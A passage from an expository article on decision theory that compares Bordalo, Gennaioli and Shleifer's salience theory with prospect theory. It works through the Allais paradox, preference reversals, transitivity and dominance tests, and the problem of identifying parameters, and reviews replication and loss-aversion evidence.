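The discount depends on a state's salience rank and not on its probability, so the relative distortion is largest for small probabilities. With δ = 0.7 and two states, a more salient state with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.0142, which is 42 percent too high. The excess is 18 percent at a probability of 0.5 and less than 2 percent at 0.95. If the state with a probability of 0.01 is instead the less salient one, its weight is only 0.0070. A local thinker therefore underweights small chances that do not stand out, whereas prospect theory's formula overweights a 1 percent chance of the best gain whatever the prize.

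Because the theory weights states by their salience rank, a state that is barely more salient than another gets the same advantage as one that is far more salient. A tiny change in a payoff can therefore cause a jump in a lottery's value. Bordalo and colleagues adopted ranks because they are easy to work with, and note that a smooth version would give the same main results.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) use δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1 as reference values but caution that these "are not a formal calibration". To provide one, Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2019), in *Salience theory*, estimate the parameters from an experiment. Their estimates broadly agree with the 2012 values but vary a great deal from person to person.

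### The Allais pair computed again

The first choice is between the gamble A and the sure 2,400, B. Since B always pays the same, there are three states:

| A pays | B pays | Probability | Salience (θ = 0.1) | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,400 | 0.01 | 0.99996 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 2,400 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.66 | 0 | 3 |

The third state adds nothing to the comparison, because the payoffs are equal. After dividing by δ, which all the terms share, the local thinker chooses B if

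−0.01 × 2,400 + δ × 0.33 × 100 < 0,

that is, if 33δ is less than 24, or δ is below about 0.73. The ranking follows from ordering and diminishing sensitivity, so the result holds for every salience function that the theory allows.

The second choice is between C (2,500 with probability 0.33) and D (2,400 with probability 0.34). Kahneman and Tversky's question does not tell people how the two draws are related. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people then imagine separate draws, which gives four states:

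| C pays | D pays | Probability | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0.33 × 0.66 = 0.2178 | 1 |
| 0 | 2,400 | 0.67 × 0.34 = 0.2278 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 2,400 | 0.33 × 0.34 = 0.1122 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 × 0.66 = 0.4422 | 4 |

The local thinker chooses C if

0.2178 × 2,500 − δ × 0.2278 × 2,400 + δ² × 0.1122 × 100 > 0.

When δ = 1, the left side is 9, the difference between the two expected values, and it grows as δ falls. A person therefore chooses C at any δ, and anyone with a δ below 0.73 chooses B and then C, as most of the 1979 subjects did.

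In the first choice only A can pay nothing, and the contrast between nothing and 2,400 is much larger than the contrast between 2,500 and 2,400. In the second choice either lottery can pay nothing, so the largest contrast is between 2,500 and nothing. In this explanation, certainty helps B only because a sure payoff leaves no state in which A wins and B pays nothing.

The two theories also differ on which choice is close. With δ = 0.7, the local thinker values A at 2,398 and B at 2,400, almost a tie, but values C at 1,168 and D at 881. In prospect theory, the choice between C and D is the close one. The 1979 majorities were almost the same size for both choices, so they don't indicate that either was harder.

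The related common-ratio effect arises even without a sure option. Most people prefer a 90 percent chance of 3,000 to a 45 percent chance of 6,000, but prefer a 0.1 percent chance of 6,000 to a 0.2 percent chance of 3,000. In both pairs the larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one, so the expected values are equal. Salience theory ranks the states the same way in both pairs, with "6,000 against nothing" first and "nothing against 3,000" second. When winning is very unlikely, these two states would cancel out without the discount, so discounting the second favours the 6,000 lottery. When winning is likely, the first state is rare because the safer lottery seldom pays nothing. If *p* is the probability of winning 3,000, the condition that Bordalo and colleagues derive for choosing the safer lottery simplifies to *p* ≥ 2/(2 + δ), which is about 0.74 for δ = 0.7.

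### One draw for both lotteries

If the contrast between states causes the Allais reversal, changing the states should remove it. Suppose a single draw decides both lotteries, as with the 100 numbered tickets that illustrated the independence axiom. Tickets 35–100 pay the same under both options, so they don't affect the choice. Only the cautious option pays on ticket 1, and the gamble pays 100 more on tickets 2–34. In both choices the local thinker therefore compares 33δ with 24. Someone with a δ below 0.73 now chooses B and D, and someone with a higher δ chooses A and C, so both obey the independence axiom.

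Prospect theory's formulas still predict B and C, since each lottery has the same payoffs and probabilities as before. Cancellation, one of Kahneman and Tversky's editing steps, could remove the shared tickets before the formulas apply, but they gave no rule for when people cancel. In salience theory, the cancellation follows from the arithmetic.

Bordalo and colleagues put both questions to people in this common-state form:

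| Answers | Share of subjects |
| --- | --- |
| B and D | 73% |
| A and C | 7% |
| B and C (the Allais pattern) | 9% |
| A and D | 11% |

About 80 percent did not reverse, and those who did were split almost evenly between the two directions, as one would expect from careless or undecided answers. Similar majorities did not reverse when a deck of cards or the next day's change in the Dow Jones index decided the payoffs. In a two-stage version, both options shared a first stage with a 66 percent chance of ending the game, which paid nothing in one case and 2,400 in the other. In both cases, about 84 percent chose the sure 2,400 for the second stage.

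Another test checked the assumption about separate draws. One group of 75 people chose between C and D in the ordinary wording, and another group of 75 saw the four states of two independent draws spelled out. C was chosen by 46 percent of the first group and 49 percent of the second. When the same people saw the common-state version, 26 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second switched from C to D, while 10 and 8 percent switched the other way. This supports the assumption, but C was much less popular in this sample than among the 1979 subjects, 83 percent of whom chose it.

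The subjects answered online surveys through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and nobody played the lotteries for real money. The common-state form changes the link between the draws, but it also divides the outcomes of C and D into more columns. *Salience or event-splitting?* objects that the experiments did not control for the effect of event-splitting, or showing one event as several sub-events. A local thinker should not react to such a division, because the theory treats states with the same pair of payoffs as one.

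### When a local thinker gambles

Salience theory also predicts when people will choose a gamble over a sure payment equal to its expected value. Suppose the sure payment is *x*. The gamble pays *x* + *g* with probability *p* and *x* − $20 otherwise, with *g* set so that the expected value is *x*. For *x* = $100 and *p* = 0.05, the gamble pays $480 or $80.

Since the averages match, the local thinker gambles exactly when the winning state is more salient than the losing one. With the example formula, this means

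(*x* + θ/2)(1 − 2*p*) > 20(1 − *p*).

The condition never holds when *p* is one half or more. For smaller *p*, whether it holds depends on the payoff level. With θ = 0.1, the local thinker gambles at *x* = $100 if *p* is below 0.44, and at *x* = $2,100 if *p* is below a threshold just under 0.50. At *x* = $20, where losing means getting nothing, *p* would have to be below 0.0025.

Bordalo and colleagues tested 35 combinations of *x* and *p*, with at least 70 answers to each. These are the percentages who took the gamble:

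| Sure payoff | *p* = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,500 | 83 | 65 | 50 | 48 | 46 | 33 | 23 |
| $2,100 | 83 | 65 | 48 | 43 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
| $400 | 60 | 58 | 44 | 47 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| $100 | 58 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 30 | 13 |
| $20 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 15 |

The theory mostly predicts the direction of the effects correctly, but not their size. Risk-taking falls as winning becomes more likely, except in the bottom row, and it rises with the payoff level when *p* is below one half. For sure payoffs of $100 or more and probabilities of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.40, the formula makes the winning state more salient, so the local thinker should gamble. No more than half the subjects gambled in any of those 12 cells. Bordalo and colleagues also simulated a population of local thinkers with a slightly curved value function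 and some randomness in their choices, and between 69 and 82 percent of them gambled in the same cells.

Prospect theory also has difficulty explaining these data. Its weighting function can explain why people gamble at low probabilities, but its 1992 value function is too straight to explain why they stop when payoffs are low. With that function, the same kind of simulation predicted that nearly everyone would choose a 1 percent chance of $2,000 over a sure $20, but only 15 percent did. A more sharply curved value function brings the predictions closer to the observed choices, and Bordalo and colleagues accept that adjusting both of prospect theory's curves recovers some of the pattern.

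The example formula also conflicts with an older result. The median subject in the 1992 experiment preferred a 5 percent chance of $100 to its expected value of $5. The local thinker prefers a gamble that pays nothing on a loss to its expected value *x* only if *x* is less than θ(1 − 2*p*)/2*p*. Preferring the 5 percent chance of $100 therefore requires a θ above 0.56. But with any θ above 0.41, the local thinker also prefers a 1 percent chance of $2,000 to a sure $20, a gamble that 85 percent of the 2012 subjects refused. No single θ can describe the typical subject in both experiments, though the graduate students of 1992 may have differed from the online workers of 2012.

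### Losses and the disease problem

Reflection lets the theory explain why people often become risk seeking when gains turn into losses. If the worst outcome of a gamble over gains stands out, reversing every sign makes it the best outcome of a gamble over losses, and it still stands out. Unlike prospect theory, salience theory produces this switch with a linear value function.

Salience also explains the choices in the disease problem. When the wording counts lives saved, saving nobody stands out from the certain 200 more than saving 600 does, and with δ = 0.7 the local thinker values the gamble at about 156 lives saved, fewer than the certain 200. When the wording counts deaths, the state with no deaths stands out, and the local thinker values the gamble at about 350 deaths, fewer than the certain 400. Like the chooser in prospect theory, the local thinker takes the zero point from the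 wording and so violates invariance.

Salience theory needs an extra assumption to explain choices between bets that mix gains and losses. Many people refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but a local thinker would accept because the $200 is the more salient payoff. Bordalo and colleagues handle this case by adding loss aversion. The chooser then refuses only if a loss counts more than 2/δ times as much as an equal gain. For δ = 0.7, that is about 2.9 times, which is higher than Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of 2.25. Bordalo and colleagues also suggest that losses might be more salient than gains of the same size, but they do not develop the idea.

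### Choosing one lottery and pricing the other higher

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses the safer of two lotteries but puts a higher price on the riskier one. The safer lottery offers a high probability of a modest prize, and the riskier one a low probability of a large prize. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described the pattern in 1971. Expected utility theory and prospect theory both rule out reversals, because in each theory the same value determines a lottery's price and whether someone chooses it over another.

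One possible explanation is intransitive preference, since the chooser seems to prefer the safer lottery to the riskier one, the riskier one to some sum of money, and that sum to the safer lottery. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) concluded that violations of transitivity and independence could not adequately explain the pattern. The main cause was that people overprice bets with a low probability of a high payoff. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman proposed that payoffs weigh more heavily in pricing than in choosing because a price and a payoff are both amounts of money.

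Salience theory needs no difference between pricing and choosing as such. Bordalo and colleagues assume that someone who prices a lottery on its own compares it with having nothing, which changes the states. Take an 80 percent chance of $100 and a 40 percent chance of $200, each worth $80 on average, and let δ = 0.7:

| | 80% chance of $100 | 40% chance of $200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value when compared with each other | $80 | $77 |
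| Value when compared with nothing | $85 | $98 |

A local thinker who compares each lottery with getting nothing overprices both, because the prize is each lottery's only salient feature. The overpricing is larger for the riskier lottery because its prize is less likely. When comparing the lotteries with each other, the local thinker gives much of the weight to the state in which only the safer one pays, and so chooses the safer one.

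It follows that reversals should disappear if people price each lottery while comparing it with the other. Bordalo and colleagues used a 97 percent chance of $4 and a 31 percent chance of $16. Each person chose between the two, priced one of them immediately afterwards, and priced the other later on its own. Those who had chosen the safer lottery gave these average prices:

| | 97% chance of $4 | 31% chance of $16 |
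| --- | --- | --- |
| Priced alone | $4.60 | $5.20 |
| Priced right after the choice | $4.30 | $4.10 |

The order of the prices switches as predicted, but the evidence is weak. Both averages for the safer lottery exceed $4, the most it can pay, so some people must have misunderstood the task. Nobody priced the same lottery twice, so the experiment can show a reversal only between groups, not in any one person. In a variant where people compared the lotteries without having to choose, they still priced the riskier one higher, though by a smaller margin than when they priced it alone. The reference value of δ, 0.7, is also slightly too high to predict a reversal for this pair. A local thinker with that value would narrowly choose the $16 lottery, which has the higher expected value, and would choose the safer one only if δ were below about 0.68.

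Salience theory predicts fewer preference reversals when people can see a second lottery while pricing the first, but in a larger test the small differences ran the other way. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and Salience in Preference Reversals*, preregistered their hypotheses and paid participants according to their decisions. In an online experiment with 256 participants, some priced each lottery with a second one on the screen, while others saw blank placeholders instead. Participants who had chosen the safer lottery priced the riskier one higher in 70 percent of cases when the second lottery was visible and 67 percent when it was not. In a laboratory experiment with 64 participants, the figures were 63 and 60 percent.

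The laboratory experiment also tested attention more directly by recording eye movements. While pricing a lottery, participants looked at the other lottery only about twice on average. Each look slightly lowered the price they gave a riskier lottery, as the theory implies, but the effect was too small to change the rate of reversals. During choices, participants' eyes moved between the two payoffs of the least salient state more often than between those of the most salient one. This fits poorly with a theory based on attention, although eye movements are an imperfect measure of the weight people give a state, since people may need longer to compare similar payoffs.

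Attention may still contribute to preference reversals in another way. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* describes an eye-tracking experiment that compared pricing lotteries in money with a non-monetary way of evaluating them. People looked more at payoffs, relative to probabilities, when they had to name a price. This favours Tversky and colleagues' 1990 explanation that asking for an amount of money draws attention to the amounts a lottery can pay.

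## Which tests can tell a rational chooser from one who follows either theory?

Prospect theory and salience theory both predict the usual answers to the Allais pair, so those answers cannot show which theory a person follows. To separate the theories, a tester needs a rule that one theory obeys and the other breaks. In this table, "breaks" means that the theory allows some choices to violate the rule, not that every choice does.

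| Rule | Expected utility | Prospect theory, 1979 | Prospect theory, 1992 | Salience theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Obeys | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks with separate draws, obeys when the common component is a shared state |
| Transitivity | Obeys | Obeys, apart from editing | Obeys | Breaks |
| Dominance | Obeys | Breaks, unless editing removes the worse option | Obeys | Obeys for two lotteries with separate draws, can break otherwise |
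| Invariance | Obeys | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Indifference to correlation | Obeys | Obeys, apart from editing | Obeys | Breaks |

Every row except invariance assumes a fixed reference point. Correlation means how the two lotteries' draws are linked, for instance whether one ticket decides both or each has its own.

A violation of independence or invariance counts against expected utility but does not distinguish prospect theory from salience theory. Tests of transitivity and correlation are more informative, and the two are closely connected.

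### Why salience theory gives up transitivity

*Correlation Made Simple* (Lanzani, 2023) showed that salience theory relaxes expected utility's transitivity axiom rather than its independence axiom, even though the Allais choices break independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's chooser ranks lotteries one by one, whereas Lanzani's sees a list of payoff pairs (*x*, *y*), with the probability of each pair, and decides whether to receive the first payoff or the second.

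Lanzani (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Salience Theory*, states the theorem. The chooser's preferences satisfy completeness, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function φ, with φ(*x*, *y*) = −φ(*y*, *x*), such that they accept the first option exactly when

Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) φ(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0.

The number φ(*x*, *y*) measures how strongly the payoffs favor the first option when it pays *x* and the other pays *y*. In expected utility theory, it is *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*). In salience theory, it is the difference between the payoffs, multiplied by a weight that increases with salience.

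Independence here applies to pairs of payoffs, one from each option. In the common-state form of the Allais questions, only the pair on tickets 35–100 changes, from (2,400, 2,400) to (0, 0). Since φ is zero for equal payoffs, the chooser must choose the same way in both questions. In the ordinary wording, the second question has different pairs, so this version of independence does not apply and the chooser may switch.

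Three lotteries show what transitivity would add. One of three equally likely tickets decides all of them:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| M | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| N | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Comparing L with M gives the pairs (20, 10), (10, 0) and (0, 20). Comparing M with N, or N with L, gives the same three pairs in a different order. Anyone who strictly prefers M to L must therefore prefer N to M and L to N, which is a cycle. A transitive chooser must be indifferent, which requires φ(20, 10) + φ(10, 0) = φ(20, 0). The same holds for any three payoffs. A φ that always adds up this way can be written as *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*), so the chooser maximises expected utility.

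The local thinker with δ = 0.7 does have cyclic preferences. They prefer M to L, N to M and L to N, because in each pair the preferred lottery pays 20 on the ticket where the other pays nothing. Bordalo and colleagues recognised the problem in an example with a die, where one lottery pays the number shown and the other pays one more, except that a six pays 1. They assume that people notice when lotteries are rearrangements of each other and discard all but one.

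That assumption no longer helps if L's highest payoff rises from 20 to 21. L then dominates M, but the local thinker still chooses M unless they spot the dominance and discard M first.

In 2011, the economists Bikhchandani and Segal published a related theorem that a preference based on regret is expected utility if it is also complete, transitive, monotonic and continuous. In *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, Chang and Liu (2024) dispute a supporting proposition that transitivity and continuity alone make the chooser indifferent between lotteries with the same distribution.

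### Salience or regret?

Regret theory (Loomes and Sugden, 1982) also compares options state by state. Its chooser perceives probabilities correctly but expects to feel regret if the other option turns out to pay more. In *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, Herweg and Müller (2019) proved that the 1982 version is a special case of salience theory, which is a special case of a more general regret theory from 1987.

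The ordering property links salience theory to regret theory. It gives more weight to a state with a wider range of payoffs, which implies that φ(20, 0) is greater than φ(20, 10) + φ(10, 0). Regret theorists assume the same inequality because they think people especially dislike large regrets. The proof covers smooth salience weights but not rank-based ones. With ranks, a state's weight depends on the other states in the problem, so no single φ works for every choice.

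Any choice between two options that fits smooth salience theory therefore also fits generalized regret theory. A test of such choices can show that someone is sensitive to correlation, but not that attention is the cause. Lanzani notes that the theories differ greatly in their neurological basis and their implications for welfare, and recommends adding neural evidence to data on choices.

The 1982 version of regret theory is easier to separate from salience theory because it makes the strength of regret depend only on the difference in utility. Two pairs of payoffs with equal utility differences must therefore have the same effect on a choice. *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty* (He, 2024) derived axioms for each theory and tested them online with 800 people. Tasks testing regret theory varied only the payments, and tasks testing salience theory varied only the probabilities. The aggregate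 results supported both theories, but violation rates for the main hypotheses ranged from 39 to 72 percent.

### Lotteries without a price

Kontek (2016) raised a more basic objection in *A critical note on Salience Theory of choice under risk*. For some probabilities, salience theory gives a lottery no certainty equivalent. It also violates monotonicity, the rule that improving a lottery should not lower its value. Kontek traced both problems to the way the theory switches between formulas when the salience ranking changes.

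The reference values δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1 produce the first problem. Suppose a local thinker must choose between a 2 percent chance of 100 and a sure sum. If the sure sum is 2.18, winning is the more salient state, and they value the gamble at 2.83. If it is 2.19, losing becomes more salient, and the gamble's value drops to 1.41. They take the gamble in the first case and the sure sum in the second, and no sum in between is exactly as good as the gamble. This happens for every winning probability between about 1.5 and 3.1 percent.

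Monotonicity can fail when a prize splits in two. The local thinker's certainty equivalent is 51.22 for a 60 percent chance of 100, but 42.55 for a plainly better lottery with a 59 percent chance of 100 and a 1 percent chance of 101. The prize of 101 is slightly more salient than the prize of 100, so the prize of 100 drops from second to third in the salience ranking and gets less weight. The local thinker would therefore choose the original lottery over a sure 50, and a sure 50 over the improved lottery. Yet they would choose the improved lottery over the original in a direct choice, so their preferences again form a cycle.

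Smooth weights solve both problems. If a state's weight is δ raised to the power of minus its salience, the 2 percent chance of 100 has a certainty equivalent of just over 2. The 60 percent lottery is worth about 53.9, and the improved version about a cent more. Köster, in *Salience Effects in Economic Choice*, proved that with continuous weights every lottery has exactly one certainty equivalent, which rises when the lottery improves. A local thinker with smooth weights also obeys dominance whenever the two lotteries have separate draws. Dominance is not guaranteed when the lotteries share a draw, and the local thinker still chooses M over the improved L.

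Kontek's objection would rule out salience theory as a standard of rational choice, but the theory is meant to describe how people choose. Birnbaum's *Violations of Monotonicity and Contextual Effects in Choice-Based Certainty Equivalents* reports an experiment in which people's choices between gambles and sums of money also violated monotonicity. This does not vindicate the rank-based formula, because the formula would have to violate monotonicity in the same choices as people do.

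Smooth weights also do not settle what happens with more than two options. In the extended theory, each lottery's payoff is compared with the average of the others in the same state. Bakó and Neszveda (2020), in *The Achilles' heel of Salience theory and a way to fix it*, give an example with two equally likely states and δ = 0.7:

| Lottery | Bad state | Good state | Expected value | Local thinker's value |
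| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 45 | 27 | 23.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 44 | 22 | 18.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 43 | 21.5 | 17.71 |
| 4 | 3 | 40 | 21.5 | 24.76 |

The local thinker chooses lottery 4, although lottery 1 pays more in both states. The payoff of 40 stands out because it is well below the others in the good state, but the extra weight it gets for standing out raises the lottery's value. Bakó and Neszveda propose that the chooser instead minimises regret, the gap between each payoff and the best one available in that state, using the same salience weights. An option that is best in every state has no regret, so the chooser always takes it. The change does not affect choices between two options when the value function is linear.

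### Dominance violations that neither theory predicts

People sometimes choose a dominated option when there are only two. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to choose an urn of 100 marbles and draw one marble from it:

| Urn A | Urn B |
| --- | --- |
| 90 red marbles win $96 | 85 green marbles win $96 |
| 5 blue marbles win $14 | 5 black marbles win $90 |
| 5 white marbles win $12 | 10 yellow marbles win $12 |

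Urn A dominates urn B because it has a higher chance of $96, an equal chance of at least $90 and a higher chance of at least $14. A majority nevertheless chose urn B. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2015) point out in *Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance as Salience Effects* that neither the 1992 version of prospect theory nor the 2012 version of salience theory can explain this, since both obey dominance here.

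Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster suggest that people compare the urns row by row. Only the middle row contains a striking difference, $14 against $90, and it favours urn B. Under their formula, anyone with a δ below 19/21, or about 0.90, chooses B. If the table has four rows, with five of urn A's $96 marbles opposite five of urn B's $12 marbles, that row becomes the most salient and the chooser takes A. Birnbaum found that dominated choices largely disappeared when the outcomes were split in a similar way.

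A harder case for this explanation is an urn B with 55 marbles that pay $96, 35 that pay $90 and 10 that pay $12. 61 percent of people still chose this urn, but the row-by-row formula predicts that choice only if δ is below 0.69, slightly less than the reference value.

These violations make dominance a useful test of whether someone chooses rationally, but a poor test of which theory they follow. Picking the dominated urn contradicts expected utility, the 1992 version of prospect theory and the original salience theory.

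### Four choosers, five questions

Four hypothetical people choose between 9 for sure and an even chance of 20 or nothing, then answer the Allais pair in its ordinary wording and in its common-state form. The first maximises expected value. The second has square-root utility and no other wealth. The third follows the 1992 version of prospect theory with the published median estimates, and the fourth is a local thinker with δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1. A and C are the risky options, and B and D are the safe ones.

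| Chooser | 9 or an even chance of 20 | Allais pair, ordinary wording | Allais pair, common states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | Gamble | A and C | A and C |
| Square-root utility | Sure 9 | B and D | B and D |
| Prospect theory, 1992 | Sure 9 | B and C | B and C |
| Salience theory | Sure 9 | B and C | B and D |

An even chance of winning 20 is worth 10 to the first chooser, 5 to the second, about 7.5 to the follower of prospect theory and about 8.2 to the local thinker. The last three would therefore refuse to pay 9 for it, even though the gamble would be favourable at that price. The second chooser refuses because each extra unit of money is worth less to them than the last, the follower of prospect theory mainly because they underweight the chance of winning, and the local thinker because getting nothing stands out. Risk aversion alone therefore can't show whether a chooser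 is rational or follows one of the two theories.

Someone who reliably chooses B and C in the ordinary Allais pair is not following expected utility, and a tester can then use the common-state form to tell a follower of prospect theory from a local thinker. But the local thinker gives the same answers in that form as the square-root chooser, so a tester who used only the common-state questions could not tell those two apart.

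Consistent answers are weaker evidence than inconsistent ones. An expected-utility maximiser with *u*(*x*) = *x*^0.8 and a local thinker with δ = 0.8 both take the sure 9 and then A and C in both forms. They answer all five questions identically, although only the maximiser has transitive preferences. The three tickets would distinguish them, because when L pays 21 the local thinker chooses M and the expected-utility maximiser chooses L.

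The prediction for prospect theory in the last column also assumes no editing. If the chooser deletes tickets 35–100 and keeps the other probabilities unchanged, both questions reduce to the choice between C and D, and they answer A and C. If they instead treat the first 34 tickets as the whole lottery, both questions become a choice between a sure 2,400 and a 97 percent chance of 2,500, and they answer B and D, like the local thinker. A switch to B and D therefore refutes prospect theory's formulas, but not a version of the theory that allows every kind of editing.

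A change of display can also affect choices for reasons unrelated to correlation. *Salience or event-splitting?* cites a 1993 study in which Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found large effects from splitting events even when the correlation stayed the same. The three tickets allow a cleaner comparison, because L, with its best payoff raised to 21, can be paired first with M and then with N in displays that both have three columns. M and N are the same lottery with its payoffs on different tickets. L is the better choice in both pairs under expected utility and under both sets of prospect-theory formulas with normal estimates, but the local thinker chooses M over L and L over N.

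Someone who picks the option that pays more on more tickets would do the reverse, choosing L over M but N over L. A test should therefore allow for both directions. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2026), in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, used Lanzani's framework to sort people into three types and found that aggregate choices responded to correlation in the opposite direction from what salience and regret theory predict. A minority of participants produced this pattern.

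Reversals in the common-state Allais questions contradict every model that keeps Lanzani's version of independence, including salience theory with smooth weights. *Axiomatizing Correlation Preference*, a paper presented at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, weakens this axiom to allow these reversals.

### Why fitted parameters mislead

Researchers often skip questions like these and instead fit a theory's formulas to a large set of choices. They then treat the estimates as measures of a person's traits, such as loss aversion or distortion of probabilities. But different combinations of traits can produce the same choices.

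Curvature of the value function can pass for probability weighting. In the 1992 study, the median price for an even chance of $100 was $36. Each of these descriptions fits that price exactly:

| Exponent of the value function | Weight given to a probability of one half |
| --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 0.68 | 0.50 |

The top row describes someone who only distorts probabilities, and the bottom row describes an expected-utility maximiser. Changing the prize does not tell them apart, because all three descriptions predict a price of $72 for an even chance of $200. More generally, someone choosing between single-prize lotteries prefers a chance *p* of *x* to a chance *q* of *y* when *w*(*p*)*x*^α is greater than *w*(*q*)*y*^α. Raising both sides to the same power changes the exponent and every decision weight without changing any choice. If every lottery has only one prize, only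 the formula that the researcher assumes for *w* can separate the exponent from the decision weights.

Lotteries with two prizes can tell these choosers apart, but the parameter estimates they give may disagree with those from other questions. Most people in the 1979 study preferred a lottery with a 25 percent chance each of 4,000 and 2,000 to one with a 25 percent chance of 6,000. A chooser who fits the 1992 estimates of prospect theory would take the chance of 6,000, because the 2,000 prize gets less weight than the 4,000 prize. With the same weights, the exponent would have to be below about 0.62, rather than the published 0.88, to reproduce the majority choice. George Wu and Richard Gonzalez obtained exponents of 0.5 and 0.37 from two other sets of choices. Bordalo and colleagues, who cite these results, take the instability as a sign that choice depends on context, though it could also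 mean that the formula is wrong.

Random error can look like an attitude to risk. Suppose each line of a list offers a choice between an even chance of winning 20 and a sure sum, which rises from 1 to 12 in steps of 1, and someone answers each line by tossing a coin. They will take the sure sum about six times, which suggests a certainty equivalent of 6.5 and strong risk aversion. If the sure sums run from 8 to 19 instead, tossing a coin would suggest a certainty equivalent of 13.5 and strong risk seeking.

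Random error can look like probability weighting. Suppose a person prices lotteries at their expected value four times out of five and otherwise names a random sum between $0 and $100. Their average price is $14 for a 5 percent chance of $100 and $86 for a 95 percent chance, as if they overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones. Their median prices stay close to $5 and $95, so this kind of error cannot explain the medians that Tversky and Kahneman reported. But it can distort models fit to averages and models that ignore error.

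Many fitted models include error by assuming that people choose the better option more often when the difference in value is larger:

probability of choosing *L* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*V*(*L*) − *V*(*M*))))

The parameter *s* measures decisiveness. At *s* = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always take the option they value more. When every payoff is a loss, prospect theory multiplies the values of both options by the loss-aversion coefficient λ, so *s* and λ affect choices only through their product. In these choices, a loss-averse person with λ = 2.25 and *s* = 0.4 behaves exactly like someone with no loss aversion (λ = 1) and *s* = 0.9.

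Adding questions about gains separates the two parameters only if the person is equally decisive about gains and losses. Otherwise, someone who is more decisive about losses will look loss averse. Lotteries that mix gains and losses provide better evidence, because the gain that just makes up for a possible loss does not depend on *s*. That gain still depends on the decision weights and the value function's curvature. The published 1992 estimates, which include a λ of 2.25, imply that a person would demand a possible gain of $274 to accept a possible loss of $100. A person with the same curvature but equal decision weights for gains and losses would need a λ of 2.43 to demand the same gain.

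## How well do the two theories predict what people choose?

Kahneman and Tversky put their 1979 questions to groups of 64 to 141 people, most of them students. Anyone who uses prospect theory to describe human choice assumes that other people, in other places, would answer similarly.

### The 1979 questions asked again

In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They converted the amounts into present-day local currency and had every participant answer every question.

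In 1979, 16 of the 17 questions produced a clear majority, and 15 of those 16 produced the same majority in the pooled 2020 sample. Within individual countries, the majorities replicated 81 percent of the time. The contrasts matter more because each pairs two questions whose usual answers together conflict with the standard theory, as in the Allais pair. Of the 13 contrasts, 12 replicated in the pooled sample, and the replication rate within individual countries was 89 percent.

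The result that did not replicate was for the choice between a 20 percent chance of 4,000 and a 25 percent chance of 3,000. In 1979, 65 percent chose the larger prize, but the 2020 sample split almost evenly. The certainty effect still replicated, because a larger share of people chose the 3,000 when it was certain.

Across all questions and countries, 77 percent of the effects were smaller than in the original study. The weakest was the reflection effect, in which people's attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses. Ten of the 13 contrasts replicated in every country, and the three that did not all concerned reflection. One of these three pairs a question about a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 with a question about the same chance of losing it. Prospect theory's account of why people buy lottery tickets and insurance is based on these two questions. The contrast between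 them replicated in 12 of the 19 countries, and it was not significant among the quarter of participants who were paid to take part.

Ruggeri and colleagues also calculate that prospect theory can account for 91 percent of the answers to the contrasts, and expected utility for about 44 percent. The 91 percent is less impressive than it looks. Each contrast has four possible pairs of answers. If expected utility allows two of them and prospect theory allows those two and one more, answers chosen by coin toss would fit prospect theory 75 percent of the time. The direction of the reversals is better evidence. People reversed as prospect theory predicts in 47 percent of cases and the other way in 9 percent.

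Few people show the whole set of departures. Ruggeri and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Millroth and colleagues, who looked for nine such reversals in each participant. Nobody showed all nine, and the most common number was two. In a similar count of the 19-country data, it was five. Prospect theory therefore predicts the majority answer to each question better than it predicts one person's answers to all of them.

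### Do losses count for more than gains?

None of the 17 questions combines a possible gain with a possible loss, so the replication did not test loss aversion directly. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient λ was 2.25. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Someone with a λ of 1.955, a straight value function and undistorted probabilities would accept a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could also win at least $196.

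Critics of loss aversion think the estimates share an error, which averaging hundreds of them would not remove. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2017) reviews the evidence and concludes that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains do. In *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, published in Scientific American, Gal wrote that price increases affect what consumers buy no more than price cuts do, and that warnings about losses persuade them no better than promises of gains.

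One alternative explanation is status quo bias. Someone who refuses a bet also leaves things as they are, so a refusal may show a preference for doing nothing. Reluctance to trade may likewise explain the endowment effect, in which owners ask more for an object than buyers will pay.

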